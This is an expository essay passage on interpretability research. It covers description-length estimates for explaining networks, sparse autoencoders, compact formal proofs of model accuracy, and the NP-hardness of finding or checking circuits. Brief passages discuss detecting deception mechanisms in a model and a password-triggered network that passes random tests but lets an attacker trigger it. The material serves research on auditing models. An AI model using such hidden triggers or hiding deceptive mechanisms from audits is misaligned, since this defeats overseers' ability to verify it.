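In an online discussion of *Sparsify* (Sharkey, 2024), a research plan built around sparse autoencoders, a commenter called Ryan argued that a full explanation of a network's behaviour probably can't be much shorter than the network. A 10-terabyte model would then need a manual of about 10 terabytes, or roughly 10 million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Using concepts people already have might cut this by a factor of 100, to 100,000 books.

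The first figure assumes one byte per character. At one bit per character, the manual would be closer to 80 million books. Starting from a requential code, which is about a sixteenth of the file's size, would reduce that to about 5 million, although a readable version might be much longer.

Lee Sharkey, who wrote the plan, accepted the estimate of 10 terabytes and replied that AI systems could do most of the work. When a person asked a question, an AI system would consult the manual or write the relevant page. Ryan thought this plausible and probably necessary, but gave it around a 5 percent chance of complete success before AI greatly speeds up the research. The person would also have to trust the AI system, whose answers, like the descriptions of activations, can be fluent and useful and still contain invented details.

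Sharkey also pointed out that the amount of explanation needed depends on the question. To check a model for deception, it might be enough to identify the parts involved in deceiving people and detect when they are active, which could mean explaining 0.0001 percent of the network. For a 10-terabyte model, that is 10 megabytes, or about ten novels. But researchers would first have to find those parts. Showing that a model contains one mechanism for deception takes much less work than showing that it contains no others, which may require at least some information about every part of the model.

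A related reply is that people rarely want a complete blueprint. Someone who asks how a car moves usually wants to know how a combustion engine works, and a drawing of every plate and cable would not help. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, notes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people understand the principles behind economies, snowflakes and brain development, but not the details. He hopes for something like a medical scan that would find most serious problems in a model, and bet that year that researchers would have it within five to ten years.

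Such a scan would still draw on a very large catalogue of features. According to Amodei, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and even a small model may have a billion. At ten words each, a billion labels would be about twice as long as English Wikipedia. The engine comparison is also limited, because the principle of combustion explains why cars move, but a mechanic who wants to know why a particular car stalls needs details about that car.

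### Proofs as explanations

In the same discussion, Erik Jenner doubted that sparse autoencoders make descriptions shorter. They add thousands of dictionary entries and lose some of the model's performance, and anyone willing to lose performance could get a shorter description by training a smaller model. Sharkey answered that the description should cover the network together with its data, meaning everything the network computes on every input. That record is far larger than the network, so a description can be longer than the weights and still compress the record. Jenner thought the idea needed a precise definition of a description's length, and Jason Gross suggested measuring the length of a formal proof.

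The overtime network shows how this works. Suppose the claim is that it always pays 30 dollars for each hour beyond the contract. For whole hours from 0 to 80, someone could check this by running the network on all 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations. A person who understands the network needs only two cases:

1. If the hours worked don't exceed the contract, then 2 × hours worked − 2 × contract hours is zero or negative. So h is 0, and so is the payment.
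2. Otherwise h is twice the number of extra hours, and the payment is 15 × 2 = 30 dollars for each.

This proof is much shorter and also covers half hours, which the 6,561 runs don't.

Real networks have less tidy weights. If training had left the first two weights at 2.01 and −1.99, the sum inside h would be too large by 0.01 × (hours worked + contract hours). If both inputs are at most 80, this error is at most 1.6, so the payment is off by at most 15 × 1.6 = 24 dollars. The explanation is still short, and the proof guarantees a limit on its error.

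*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to very small transformers with one layer and one attention head. Their main task was to output the largest of four numbers. Gross describes the method in *40* (Filan, 2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP. Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that calculates a minimum accuracy for any set of weights, with an argument that this minimum is always valid. The second is a run of that program on the actual weights. The proof's length is roughly the time it takes to check, and its quality is how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy.

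One can prove how accurate a network is without understanding it, by running it on every input. If each input is a sequence of four numbers, and each number has 64 possible values, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. Checking only half of them proves an accuracy of at least 50 percent, if the network gets that half right. The full check takes only a minute or so, but for sequences of 20 numbers there would be more than 10³⁶ inputs.

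A shorter proof groups the inputs. For example, it might group them by the largest number, the next largest and the number in the position where the network gives its answer. That makes at most 64³ = 262,144 cases, and in each one the proof has to cover the worst-case choice of the other numbers. Using only two of these properties leaves at most 4,096 cases, but the proof then uses less information about each input and usually guarantees a lower accuracy. Understanding the network helps in choosing groups of inputs on which it behaves similarly. Gross concludes that reasonably short proofs can't be found without this understanding.

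The main obstacle is noise. Suppose there are 10,000 errors, each 0.01 in size and as likely to be positive as negative. Their sum is typically about 1, because most of them cancel. A worst-case proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives 100. Ruling this out requires examining the errors in detail, which makes the proof long again. Gross and colleagues call these *structureless errors* and identify the way they compound as a key challenge.

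The same difficulty arises with overlapping features. Random directions in an activation with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so they barely interfere. But a proof needs a limit on the interference, and the obvious way to get one is to compare every pair of features, which means about 500 billion comparisons for a dictionary of a million entries. Gross suggests retraining networks to suppress noise that does nothing, and arranging features systematically so that a short argument covers them all. In 2025 Gross was also trying to build proofs from *crosscoders*, which are sparse autoencoders trained on several layers at once.

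Metacast's *40*, a page of notes on the same interview, lists two later papers in this line of work, one on networks that perform group operations and one on the nonlinear layers of a modular addition network. Both papers still study small networks that do mathematical tasks. Gross knows of no fundamental barrier to applying the approach to larger networks but doesn't expect proofs about models like GPT-4 soon. Gross now values the approach mostly as a way to grade explanations.

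This measure of understanding is better than Rao's because it includes the work of checking. Given the weights and the text, a short program can print everything Qwen3-8B computes on a 15-trillion-token corpus, so the Kolmogorov complexity of that output is not much larger than that of the weights and text together. But running the program takes about 10²³ multiplications, or about 15 trillion per weight. A proof that avoided most of this work would be a large compression even if it were as long as the weight file. AlphaZero's short recipe does not count as a compression under this measure, because it takes so long to run.

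### How hard it is to find a short explanation

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it can take an impractical amount of computation. Suppose a network has to output 1 for each of 1,000 kinds of work shift that qualify for extra pay. Each hidden unit responds to some of these kinds, and the network outputs 1 if any unit responds. The smallest circuit that preserves the output is the smallest group of units that together respond to all 1,000 kinds.

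This is the *set cover* problem, which is NP-hard. A fast method that solved every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which most experts think no fast method exists. With 100 units, there are about 10³⁰ possible groups to check. A simple shortcut is to keep adding the unit that covers the most remaining kinds. In this example, it always finds a circuit at most about 7.5 times as large as the smallest.

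These results concern the hardest cases, and trained networks may be easier. Developers can also make the search easier by training sparse models. Gao and colleagues found that larger sparse models offered a better balance between ability and readability. Their pruning method finds circuits that are small enough for most purposes, though it doesn't guarantee that they are the smallest.

Checking a short explanation can be just as hard. A network with yes-or-no inputs can represent a logical formula, and output 1 only when the inputs make the formula true. The explanation "the output is always 0" is then correct only if the formula has no solution, and deciding whether it has one is another NP-hard problem. Testing random inputs helps little. If only one combination of 256 inputs gives a 1, as with a secret password, the explanation has an average error of 2⁻²⁵⁶ and would pass as many random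 tests as anyone could run, but an attacker who knew the password could still make the network output 1.

*Competing with sampling*, by the AI alignment research group ARC, sets a goal that doesn't require a complete proof. The goal is to find methods that use a network's structure to reveal more about its outputs than running it on random inputs would. Random inputs set a low standard for rare failures, because a tester needs about 3 million runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million inputs.
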